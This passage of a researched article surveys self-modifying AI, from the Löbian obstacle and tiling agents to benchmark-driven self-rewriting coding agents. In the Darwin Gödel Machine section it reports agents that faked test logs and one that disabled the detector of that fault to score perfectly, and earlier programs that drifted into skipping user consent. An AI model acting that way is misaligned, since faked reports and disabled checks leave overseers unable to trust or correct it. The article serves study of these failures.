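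The choice of program to edit also made a difference. Three other models, including Qwen3 Coder, worked on the same 42 failures for six generations. When they edited the failed program, 14 were still unsafe at the end, but only one was when they started from the original each time. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder.

In a longer experiment, the models optimised 72 initially correct programs that needed a user's consent. Unsafe behaviour appeared at some point in 61 of them when the models edited the latest version, and in 63 when they always edited the original. But far more of the failed programs recovered when the models edited the original, so 90.3% of the 72 were safe by the end, compared with 33.3% when the models edited the latest version.

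Programs still improved under strict selection. On all four kinds of task, the researchers tried running the full set of tests from the start and, separately, going back to an earlier version that passed the current tests. With either method, every final program was fully correct, and the final programs used on average over 43% less computation to run than the original. This figure excludes the computation used for testing, which can exceed the savings if a program runs only a few times before the next rewrite.

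## Whether a prover can trust its successor

Chip engineers keep the same simple checker throughout a proof, but a Gödel machine may replace its checker along with the rest of its software. In October 2004, Yudkowsky asked on a mailing list how the machine could justify replacing its checker. His thread, "A difficulty with AI reflectivity", connected the Gödel machine with seed AI, and the problem it raised later became a research topic at his institute.

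### The exchange of October 2004

A new proof checker is useful only if the statements it accepts are true. Yudkowsky argued that before a Gödel machine switches to a new checker, it must prove that the checker accepts only true statements. Löb's theorem seemed to rule this out, because it limits what a formal system can prove about the truth of its own theorems.

In a reply to Yudkowsky, Michael Roy Ames pointed out that people avoid the problem by accepting some doubt and checking their conclusions against the world. He thought a designed AI could do the same, with as little doubt as its designers chose. But a Gödel machine requires a proof, and even small doubts add up over a long series of rewrites.

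Two other replies proposed easier things to prove. Ben Goertzel suggested that the machine need only show that any statement the new checker accepts is either true or one the old checker would have accepted. Wei Dai thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood the purpose of a new prover, which Dai took to be finding the same proofs faster. The machine would then only have to show that the old and new provers prove exactly the same statements, which is trivial for an exact copy.

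Yudkowsky answered that equivalence doesn't show that a rewrite raises expected utility. Suppose the machine's starting program keeps pressing a button that gives it the equivalent of an electric shock. A rewrite that does the same thing twice as fast gives it twice as many shocks. To count a speed-up as an improvement, the machine has to assume that the existing program works.

He saw a possible repair, which was to divide the machine into two compartments with different acceptance tests:

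- A new checker passes if the machine proves that the old checker would have accepted everything the new one accepts.
- Any other rewrite passes if the machine proves that it raises expected utility, on the assumption that the checker accepts only correct theorems.

This gives up part of Schmidhuber's design, because the machine no longer applies one test to everything. Some parts, such as the connection between the checker and the rest of the software, must also stay fixed. Yudkowsky warned that he had not formalised the idea and that it might contain a "catastrophic flaw". He also didn't know how the machine would decide that an acceptable new checker was better than the old one.

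Dai replied that the compartments were unnecessary. The designers could choose the axioms so that the only way to prove a new checker worthwhile was to prove that it accepts the same proofs faster. Yudkowsky asked which axioms would do this. He could imagine proving that a shortcut always gives the same answer as a full search, as mathematicians have done for a method that chess programs use. Proving that a shortcut is probably worth using even though it sometimes fails seemed to him a different kind of problem, and he knew of no formal system for it. Designers could add an axiom that faster checking is valuable, but the machine would then rely on their judgement of its present software.

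Even a working repair would not have satisfied Yudkowsky "for a true seed AI", because he wanted an AI that could consider whether classical or intuitionistic mathematics is better. Intuitionistic mathematics rejects some classical proofs, such as those that show something exists without giving a way to find it. Dai's test would forbid a switch between the two, because they accept different proofs. Yudkowsky's own test would allow a switch from classical to intuitionistic mathematics but not back, because a new checker must not accept any proof that the old one would reject.

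Goertzel suggested that an AI with inconsistent beliefs could escape the limits of its axioms, though at obvious risk. Yudkowsky liked the idea of a logic in which one contradiction doesn't imply every other statement, because it would make an AI safer, but he saw no value in the contradictions themselves. An inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, but it can also prove any other statement.

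### Löb's theorem

Gödel built a sentence that asserts its own unprovability. The logician Leon Henkin later asked about a sentence that asserts its own provability: is it provable? Martin Löb proved his theorem in 1955 to answer this question, as an essay in Inference explains. Let $T$ be a formal system strong enough for arithmetic, and let $\Box P$ mean that $T$ can prove the statement $P$. The sign $\vdash$ means "proves". Löb's theorem is:

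$$\text{If } T \vdash \Box P \to P, \text{ then } T \vdash P.$$

In words, $T$ can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" only when it can prove $P$ itself. Henkin's sentence is equivalent to the statement that it is provable, so $T$ can prove that the sentence is true if it is provable. By the theorem, $T$ can therefore prove the sentence itself.

One way to derive the theorem uses another of Gödel's results from 1931, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency:

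1. Suppose $T$ proves that $P$ is true if it is provable. Make a new system, $T^*$, by adding to $T$ the axiom that $P$ is false.
2. $T^*$ proves that $T$ cannot prove $P$, because otherwise $P$ would be true.
3. If $T^*$ contained a contradiction, then assuming $P$ false would lead to a contradiction, and $T$ could prove $P$. $T^*$ has just ruled this out, so $T^*$ proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, $T^*$ must then be inconsistent.
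5. Assuming $P$ false therefore does lead to a contradiction, so $T$ proves $P$.

### How the theorem stops a prover from copying itself

Suppose a program that controls a house's heating acts only after proving in $T$ that the action is safe. The next action it evaluates is to install an exact copy of itself on a faster chip and hand over control to it.

1. The controller needs a proof in $T$ that handing over control is safe.
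2. By reading the code, it can prove that the copy will take only actions that the copy has proved safe in $T$.
3. To conclude that those actions will be safe, it needs a further statement: if $T$ proves that an action is safe, the action is safe. It can't predict what the copy will do, so it needs this statement for every possible action.
4. One possible action is switching off the heating on a freezing night. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove "if this is provably safe, it is safe" only if $T$ can prove that it is safe.
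5. The same is true of every other action. Either $T$ proves that all of them are safe, and its proofs are worthless, or the controller can't complete the argument and doesn't install the copy.

This is the Löbian obstacle. The copy is exactly as safe as the original, and anyone who believes that $T$ proves only true statements can see this. But the controller can't use that belief, because it can't prove in $T$ that $T$ proves only true statements.

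One commenter on *AI reflection problem* proposed that the original trust only proofs written out in full. The original can check any such proof, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop it from accepting the conclusion. But the original has to decide before the copy has found its proofs, so it needs a guarantee that covers every proof the copy might find. This brings back the general statement in step 3.

A limit on the length of proofs doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses Andrew Critch's bounded form of the theorem, which concerns a statement that depends on a number $k$. If a system can prove that, for every sufficiently large $k$, the statement is true if it has a proof within the length limit $k$, then the statement does have such a proof once $k$ is large enough. For one fixed limit, the system could in principle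 check every proof up to that length and confirm that none has a false conclusion, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the limit.

The same paper also uses the theorem to reach a more welcome result. Two identical programs, each of which cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, do cooperate when the limit on their proof search is high enough. Finding the proof causes them to cooperate, whereas proving that an action is safe does not make it safe.

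### Whether comparing utilities avoids the obstacle

A Gödel machine only has to prove that switching to its successor has a higher expected utility than continuing to search. It doesn't have to prove that its successor is safe or that its checker is correct. People have disagreed about whether this avoids the obstacle.

A commenter on *AI reflection problem* asked why consistency should matter at all, since adopting an inconsistent prover will usually earn less reward and the expected utility already takes this into account. Another commenter agreed that comparing the new program with the old one avoids some of the difficulties, but found it odd that the machine might agree to turn into a certain program and still refuse to let the same program replace it in any other way.

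The main reply was that the machine can't calculate a successor's expected utility without predicting what the successor will do, which depends on what the successor's prover will prove. Since the machine can't assign probabilities to mathematical statements, it can't treat the prover as 99% likely to be consistent and average the utility over the two cases.

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) found a similar problem with estimating the value of waiting rather than rewriting now. The machine can't prove that its present axioms are consistent. If they are not, its current search might reach a contradiction and use it to "prove" any rewrite worthwhile, which by luck could be the best possible one. Since the machine can't rule this out, it can't put a low enough upper limit on the value of waiting to prove that a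 given rewrite is strictly better.

The lever example still holds despite this argument, because its axioms limit what any program can earn, so even a lucky contradiction could not lead to earning more than going to the lever at once would. The 0.9-point rewrite that left the searcher running also has a good defence, since the same searcher, with the same faults, would be running with or without the rewrite.

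A rewrite that speeds up the searcher has neither defence. Finding rewrites sooner helps only if they tend to be good, and the machine accepts them because it has proved that they are. To show that it can rely on such proofs, the machine needs the kind of general statement that Löb's theorem prevents it from proving. The obstacle is therefore most serious for the rewrites that make recursive self-improvement possible, and much less serious for those that only change how the machine acts.

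Keeping the checker fixed is a sensible precaution but doesn't solve this problem. *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* describes a strict version of the theorem prover Nuprl that breaks every inference down into a few primitive rules. Nuprl's users have sometimes added faster routines, and a faulty routine would make the prover incorrect. The six proof instructions of a Gödel machine are like the strict version, but they can't show that the axioms are true.

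The obstacle is consistent with Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which is about rewrites the machine has already justified. But it raises doubts about how often the machine could replace its prover, and Schmidhuber claimed that ability as the machine's main advantage over Hutter's designs.

### How the problem became a research programme

Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that he had used the Gödel machine only to make a deeper problem clear. He returned to the problem in a talk at the 2011 Singularity Summit, and in 2013 he and Marcello Herreshoff published a paper on "tiling agents". A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with the same goals, and these approve others in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

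Yudkowsky announced the paper in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. As in his chip comparison, he wanted something like proof because even small risks add up over many rewrites. Testing on sample problems always leaves such a risk. He thought proof especially suited the early stages of self-modification, since a computer chip is a far more predictable environment than the outside world.

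The seed AI of 2002 was meant to judge its rewrites by understanding them. In the new work, Yudkowsky and his colleagues studied much simpler agents that accept a rewrite on the basis of a proof, as a Gödel machine does. Yudkowsky didn't expect a real AI to work this way. He compared the paper to a description of how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a description is very far from a working chess program, but he thought that anyone who couldn't give one was confused about chess, and that the same was true of self-modification.

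The Gödel machine also raised one of the paper's open problems, which is how an agent with limited computing power should decide which rewrites to accept. It can't find the best one, and a rule that accepts anything good enough is too weak. Yudkowsky called Schmidhuber's rule, which compares switching now with continuing to search, "underspecified". The paper included only a very crude extension to probabilities and expected utility.

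One critic in the discussion thought this model had only a tiny chance of being relevant. The critic suggested that a self-improving AI could just as well resemble the Chinese economy, or a chess program that adjusts its own scoring rules, and that $10^{10}$ other models might be as plausible. The critic thought it would be better to wait until people knew what real AI looked like. Yudkowsky answered that any precise model lets people state exactly what it fails to do.

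The critic has so far been mostly right about relevance. The coding agents that now rewrite themselves accept changes based on test scores, so Löb's theorem has not limited them. But each new version may pass its tests and still contain a serious fault, which is the weakness that made Yudkowsky look for proofs.

### Successors with weaker axioms

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker set of axioms. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus axioms stating that whatever $T_0$ proves is true. $T_2$ extends $T_1$ in the same way, and so on. Löb's theorem allows this because no system in the series has to prove that its own theorems are true.

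An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, which can approve one that uses $T_5$, and so on until the series ends at $T_0$ after seven rewrites. Yudkowsky described the shortest case in 2004, in which a prover with "Theory-1" writes a prover with "Theory-0", which can't approve any more rewrites.

The method gives the agent a proof that its successor's reasoning is correct, but the designers have to decide in advance how many rewrites the agent may need. If they start with $T_{1000}$, it can rewrite itself a thousand times, but each version can prove less than the one before, even though the program was supposed to keep getting better at reasoning.

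### An agent that can justify small changes

Fallenstein and Soares, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examined an agent very similar to a Gödel machine. They treated the agent's future versions as part of the world, so the agent has to work out what they will do. Some earlier models of intelligence don't face the problem of trusting a successor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes Hutter's ideal agent AIXI as "dualistic", because it exists outside its environment and so doesn't need to reason about itself.

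Their agent has a default policy, which may be to do nothing, and a suggester, a clever program that its designers don't fully trust. When the agent makes an observation $o$, the suggester may propose an action $a$, with a proof that

$$EU(o, a) \ge EU(o, \text{default action})$$

where $EU$ is expected utility. The agent checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent takes action $a$, and otherwise it takes the default action. As long as the axioms are true, it does at least as well as the default policy, however bad the suggester is.

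Suppose the suggester proposes a small rewrite that leaves this arrangement in place, with a new suggester and a new default policy. The agent can try to justify it as follows:

1. If the new version always took its default actions, it would do at least as well as the old default action. This is an assumption about the world.
2. The new version departs from its default policy only when it has a proof that another action is at least as good. The agent can establish this from the code.
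3. Whatever the new version proves is true.
4. The new version therefore does at least as well as its own default policy, and so at least as well as the old default action.

If the old default action is worth 5 points and the new default policy is also worth 5, the new version is worth at least 5. The agent doesn't need to know what the new suggester will propose.

If both versions use the same axioms, the obstacle appears in step 3. With ZFC, the agent can't prove that step, so it can't make even this harmless change. The designers could add the step as an axiom, but the axioms would then be inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, the agent could prove that every action is at least as good as the new default, and therefore that the new default is the worst possible policy.

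Fallenstein and Soares used a case they called the procrastination paradox to show what too much trust can do. An agent's only goal is for someone or something to press a certain button at some point. It can press the button now or leave its code and the button as they are. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the goal is met, so waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed.

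An agent that uses ZFC can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. The obstacle that stops it from making harmless rewrites also stops it from making the mistake of waiting. *The Self-Improvement Problem* says such research aims to let an agent reason about its successors without "collapsing into inconsistency or conservatism", and the button example shows how hard it is to avoid both.

Fallenstein had found a better series of axiom systems, in which the numbers go up instead of down. For every $n$, and for statements $\varphi$ of a certain kind,

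$$T_n \vdash \forall k: \Box_{T_{n+1}}\varphi(k) \to \varphi(k)$$

Each system in the series proves that the next one is right about these statements. The series has no end, and every system in it proves only true statements, so an agent can approve an unlimited number of rewrites.

This approach requires $\varphi$ to be a statement that, if false, a program could refute by checking a finite stretch of the future. "The AI never destroys the world" qualifies in a world that a computer could simulate, because if it is false, the simulation will reach the disaster. No finite wait can refute "Something will press the button eventually", so the restriction excludes that statement and blocks the argument for waiting.

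To bring expected utility into this form, Fallenstein and Soares gave later rewards less weight. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2, and the steps after the tenth have a total weight of 1/512. If a rewrite is worse than the default, a long enough finite calculation will show it, because the remaining steps have too little weight to make up the difference.

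The agent has to give up goals that don't depend on when something happens, and it needs a computable world. It still has to prove that the new default policy is good enough, which is much easier for a small change than for a new kind of mind. Fallenstein and Soares also used a weaker test than Schmidhuber's, requiring a change to be at least as good ("≥") rather than strictly better (">"). They could not extend their proof to Gödel machines, and they considered the whole problem open.

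### Probabilities for mathematical statements

If being certain of its own reasoning causes problems for a system, a high probability might be enough. Paul Christiano, working with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz, proposed a way for a system to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* shows why this is difficult with a sentence that is true if the system gives it a probability below 30% and false otherwise. A system that can work out exactly what probability it gave the sentence can also work out whether the sentence is true, and so can tell that the probability is wrong.

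In Christiano's method, the system has only approximate information about its own probabilities. It can establish that the probability of this sentence is between 29.99% and 30.01%, but not on which side of 30% it lies. This avoids the contradiction and loses almost no precision. The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but gives no way to calculate them. The method's inventors had not shown that it overcomes the Löbian obstacle, and Fallenstein found in 2014 that it allows the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

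Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, gives a way to calculate the probability that a mathematical statement is true. It treats the probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The algorithm keeps adjusting its prices so that no trader who can calculate bids reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. It might assign a probability of 0.95 to the statement that an encryption method has no fast attack, long before anyone has a proof.

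The same idea gives the algorithm a kind of self-trust. Suppose it prices a statement at 0.5 today but expects to price it at 0.7 next week. A trader could buy now and sell next week. If the algorithm kept making this mistake, the trader could profit without limit, so in the long run today's prices have to agree with the prices it expects later. It relies on its later beliefs without having to prove them correct.

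This approach gives up certainty and has other limitations. Its guarantees apply only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. It also relies on later beliefs of the same algorithm, whereas a self-rewriting program has to evaluate a different one. The program also needs a rule for choosing actions to decide on a rewrite. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for work on tiling, the researcher Abram Demski described a "limited tiling result" for a decision rule that uses logical induction and hoped to improve on it.

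### Recent work on tiling

Logicians have also looked for systems of belief in which the obstacle doesn't arise. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies three common assumptions that lead to Löb's theorem when an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs:

- An agent that believes $P$, and believes that $P$ implies $Q$, also believes $Q$.
- An agent that believes something also believes that it believes it.
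- An agent believes everything that the logic can prove.

Several standard logics of knowledge and belief use these assumptions and become inconsistent for such an agent. The paper offers two that stay consistent and argues that they still describe human-like belief well. Any consistent logic for such an agent must weaken some part of the usual account of an ideal reasoner. It would also describe only what the agent believes, leaving open which rewrites the agent should accept.

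Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs that some agents that maximise expected utility do tile. The proofs use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent judges its actions by the probabilities it started with, even after it has learned more.

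A bet shows why this matters for self-modification. Someone is about to toss a fair coin. On heads, she will pay the agent 100 points, but only if she has correctly predicted that the agent would pay her 10 points on tails. Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45 points. After tails, paying only loses 10 points, so an ordinary agent would refuse. It therefore has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss into a program that will pay. An updateless agent has no such reason, because it still follows the plan that was best at the start and will pay anyway.

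They prove that an agent of this kind never strictly prefers a rewrite to the best action that leaves its code alone, which favors stability. But the agent may be indifferent between keeping its code and changing it, and the theorem doesn't determine which it will do. The theorem also doesn't help the agent find a rewrite that would make it more capable.

According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the theorem assumes that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning it already knows every consequence of its beliefs. Such an agent would know what any program will do and would never need a better prover. The assumption therefore removes much of the problem Yudkowsky raised in 2004, which was how to trust a successor whose conclusions one can't foresee.

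The same work tries to do without omniscience. If the agent can settle for less than the best possible result, it may replace one of the theorem's assumptions with a condition it can check. If it needs the best result, it has to explore its environment. Exploration could be harmful for an agent that can't undo its mistakes, such as a heating controller that tries leaving the heat off on a freezing night.

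*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* proposes replacing exact verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. This fits language models better, since nobody can write down axioms that fully describe what their weights do. But someone has to renew that trust whenever the period ends, and any renewal could be a mistake.

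## Coding agents that test their rewrites on benchmarks

Language models revived the idea of a program that rewrites itself, because the code changes they propose often work, whereas Eurisko's edits to its own control code always caused bugs. But it is very hard to prove in advance that a change will help a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new tool for running tests, which may help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another. The paper keeps Schmidhuber's aim of a program that rewrites its own code, but replaces the proof with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that a computer can mark.

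Two earlier programs could already rewrite their own code. The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues released in 2023, starts with a short program called an improver, which uses a language model to improve other programs. The improver's score depends on how good those programs become, so it can also try to raise its score by rewriting its own code. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, note that the Self-Taught Optimizer discovered search strategies such as genetic algorithms. Gödel Agent, which Xunjian Yin and colleagues released in 2024 and published in 2025, uses a single program both to do its tasks and to rewrite itself. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), it can also edit the procedure it uses for rewriting.

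Both programs change only their scaffold. Another weakness is that an agent may get better at its task, such as answering questions about a text, without getting better at rewriting its own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by making programming the task.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one deliberately simple agent. The agent has a language model, a tool for running commands, and an editing tool that can only show or overwrite whole files. An archive stores this agent and its descendants. Each round has five steps:

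1. The system chooses a parent from the archive.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of a task it failed, and the test results. It proposes one improvement that should help with any programming project.
3. The parent makes this improvement in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it may go on to 50 more, and the best agents on one of the benchmarks attempt another 140.
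5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks it solves and $n$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half its tasks and has nine such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. One that solves only 20% but has no children gets 0.047, so it is almost as likely to become a parent.

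A Gödel machine makes a rewrite only if the expected gain is positive. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps almost any child agent that works, and uses benchmark scores to decide which agents get more children and which one to select at the end. This allows changes that become useful only later. Two of its best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which consists of real problems reported in open-source Python projects, the agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents learned to view selected lines of a file and replace short pieces of text. They also began to make several attempts at a task and let a model choose the best.

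To find out what produced these gains, the researchers removed parts of the system. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in the subsets used in the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| No self-modification, so the starting agent writes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
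| The best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |

When the starting agent wrote every edit, the system still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench, so most of the improvement did not require recursion. The other 11 points are evidence that better agents also write better edits. About 51% of the child agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with about 33% when the starting agent wrote every edit. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its ten-point lead there is probably not due to chance.

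Always choosing the best-scoring agent has the same weakness as the greedy machine in the two-lever example, which takes an immediate gain and misses a larger one. The archive made an even bigger difference, since the system hardly improved without it. Without an archive, one bad edit becomes the starting point for every later edit.

The improvements did not always carry over to other models. The best SWE-bench agent raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%, although the search had used an older model. The best Polyglot agent, which the search had tested with OpenAI's o3-mini, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Some of that agent's edits may have mainly compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini.

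### The cost of testing

A Gödel machine does most of its work finding a proof, which is then easy to check. A coding agent, by contrast, spends more on testing a rewrite than on writing it. Fu and colleagues measured a cost of about 12 cents for one edit and $6 for testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks.

One SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) estimates that a full run with newer models costs about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot.

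Fu and colleagues reduced the cost by having a language model read the code of two agents and choose the more promising one, without seeing the benchmark tasks or results. Each comparison costs about 4 cents, and the search can use the model's choice before the tests finish. After 30 edits, at a cost of about $150, their best agent solved 35.1% of Polyglot, and three repeat runs gave between 32.0% and 35.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 30.7% with the same model doing the tasks. But newer models wrote the edits and judged the agents, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the judging method.

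Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to judge its own design in roughly this way, by reading it and predicting how well it would work. In this system, the judge only guides the search, and the benchmark provides the final score.

### A perfect score without a repair

Sakana AI, which took part in the project, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that some agents claimed to have tested their code when they had not, and wrote false logs in which every test passed. The logs stayed in the agents' working records, and the agents later treated their code as tested.

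The researchers scored how well an agent avoided this fault and set the system to improve that score. Many of the rewrites addressed the fault. But one agent still had the fault and got a perfect score by disabling the means of detecting it, which its instructions had told it not to do.

The thermostat that warmed its own sensor did much the same, as did the Eurisko heuristic that added its name to other heuristics' discoveries. A proof would not have prevented this behavior, just as a proof would not stop a Gödel machine from taping down its reward button.

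The researchers caught the agent because the archive records every edit, and this edit was easy to recognise. Checking edits will get harder if agents make many more of them or write code that people struggle to follow.

Another defence is to hide the test from the agent. Darzi and colleagues mention a system called AIDE², which keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. The agent can't change the test, but it can still become good at the kind of task tested without becoming good at what its designers wanted. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, o1 had access to the benchmark's private tests when it diagnosed a failure. Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the edits and found no sign that the agents had memorised answers.

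### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent which solves more tasks will also produce better descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents from finished searches by comparing the score that had guided the search with the best score among each agent's descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. A weaker agent may therefore start a line that keeps improving after a stronger agent's line has stalled.

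Their Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore scores an agent by its clade, which is the biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. If $C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$, the score is

$$\widehat{CMP}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed in } C(a)}{\text{tests passed in } C(a) + \text{tests failed in } C(a)}$$

Suppose agent A passes 5 of its 10 tests, and its two children pass 3 of 10 each. A's clade has passed 11 of 30 tests, or 37%. Agent B passes 4 of 10, but its two children pass 6 and 8, so B's clade has passed 18 of 30, or 60%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A as a parent, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B.

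The choice is partly random. For each agent, the system draws a random number from a range around its clade's pass rate, then picks the agent with the highest number. The range is wider for clades with fewer tests, so agents from these clades are sometimes picked even when their pass rate is lower. The system also runs tests one at a time and gives more of them to agents that are doing well, so it wastes fewer tests on poor agents and the clade's pass rate depends more on its best members.

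The clade score predicted descendants' success better, with correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues left out the test results most closely tied to the outcome being predicted, so that the score would not already include it. Both correlations give more weight to predictions based on more tests. Without this weighting, the SWE-bench correlation falls to 0.51, compared with 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

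Wang and colleagues also proved a theorem that connects this approach with the original Gödel machine. They define an agent's clade-metaproductivity as the score they expect from the best agent in its clade when the search ends. A program that knew this value exactly could make the same decisions about rewrites as a Gödel machine, under four assumptions:

- Only the final agent's score counts, and the system earns no reward during the search.
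- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result does not depend on when it takes a test or what happened before.
- Finding proofs costs nothing.
- Each rewrite uses exactly one unit of the budget.

Clade-metaproductivity is compatible with the Gödel machine's approach because a target theorem also accounts for everything a rewrite may lead to. But the assumptions behind the Huxley-Gödel Machine's theorem remove much of what made Schmidhuber's problem hard. His machine has a single lifetime, loses reward while it searches, and may do damage it cannot undo. The Huxley-Gödel Machine can also only estimate clade-metaproductivity. Its theorem therefore identifies a useful quantity to estimate, but does not give the system a Gödel machine's guarantee.

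In the main comparison, each method could run 800 tests. One of the methods was the Self-Improving Coding Agent, an earlier system that always edits its best version so far.

| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks (%) | Processor hours | Polyglot (%) | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0 | – | 20.3 | – |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0 | did not finish | 25.4 | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3 | 1,231 | 27.1 | 2,385 |
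| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7 | 517 | 30.5 | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved only two more of 60 SWE-bench tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its saving in computing time is more convincing, though part of that comes from running edits and tests in parallel.

In a longer run on 500 SWE-bench tasks, the agent improved from 53.2% to 61.4% with GPT-5 mini. When Wang and colleagues then ran it with GPT-5 on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, it solved 57.3%. The best officially checked agent designed by people had solved 56.7%, using a different model. On the 207 tasks that were not among the 500, the two agents differed by a single task, so the result supports a claim that the agent matched human designers, but not that it surpassed them. The gain over the starting agent is clearer. With GPT-5 mini, the score on those 207 tasks rose from 34.8% to 40.1%.

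### Rewriting the part that proposes rewrites

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step that turns a failure log into a proposed edit is fixed, and its instructions are about programming. This works as long as agents that are better at programming are also better at improving themselves. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that this approach fails for other skills, because an agent that gets better at writing poetry may get no better at changing its code.

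A hyperagent is a single program in which one part does the task and another proposes and makes edits, including to itself. Zhang and colleagues kept the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and tried the method on two tasks outside programming. The agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper in the first task, and wrote a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot in the second. The search used a walking task for the robot, and the final test was to raise its body as high as possible. The table shows median scores over five runs, where 1 is a perfect score for paper review.

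| Version | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, designed for programming | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagent that cannot change how it makes edits | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Full hyperagent | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The full hyperagent did at least as well as the version that people had adapted, although its small lead could be due to chance. The zeros for paper review exaggerate the improvement. The starting program gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from learning the format rather than learning to judge papers. On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as the original Darwin Gödel Machine.

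Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a hyperagent had become better at improving programs in general. They took the editing part from hyperagents that had worked on papers and robots, kept it fixed, and gave it 50 attempts to improve a program that graded solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The median gain was 0.62, compared with 0 for the original editing part. Moving only the task-solving part to the new problem gave a gain of 0.10.

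This is some of the most direct evidence so far that a program has improved its own ability to make improvements. The successful hyperagents had added records of past scores and a memory of what they had tried. One note described an early version as accurate but too harsh and a later one as better balanced, and included a proposal to combine them.

The advantage shrank with more time. When hyperagents could keep changing how they made edits, those with experience of other tasks reached 0.64 after 200 rounds and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experience may therefore have saved time without raising the level the agents could eventually reach. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

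### Evaluators that improve during the search

All these systems need a way to score their agents, but many tasks have no automatic test. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the search improve the evaluators as well as the agents. For research papers, for example, the search evolves both writers and reviewers.

The search runs in periods called epochs. During each epoch, the same reviewer scores all the writers, while new reviewers try to predict human decisions about a separate set of papers. At the end of the epoch, the best new reviewer replaces the current one if it predicted those decisions better. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer. This prevents the problem in the safety experiments described earlier, where scores from outdated tests kept unsafe programs in first place.

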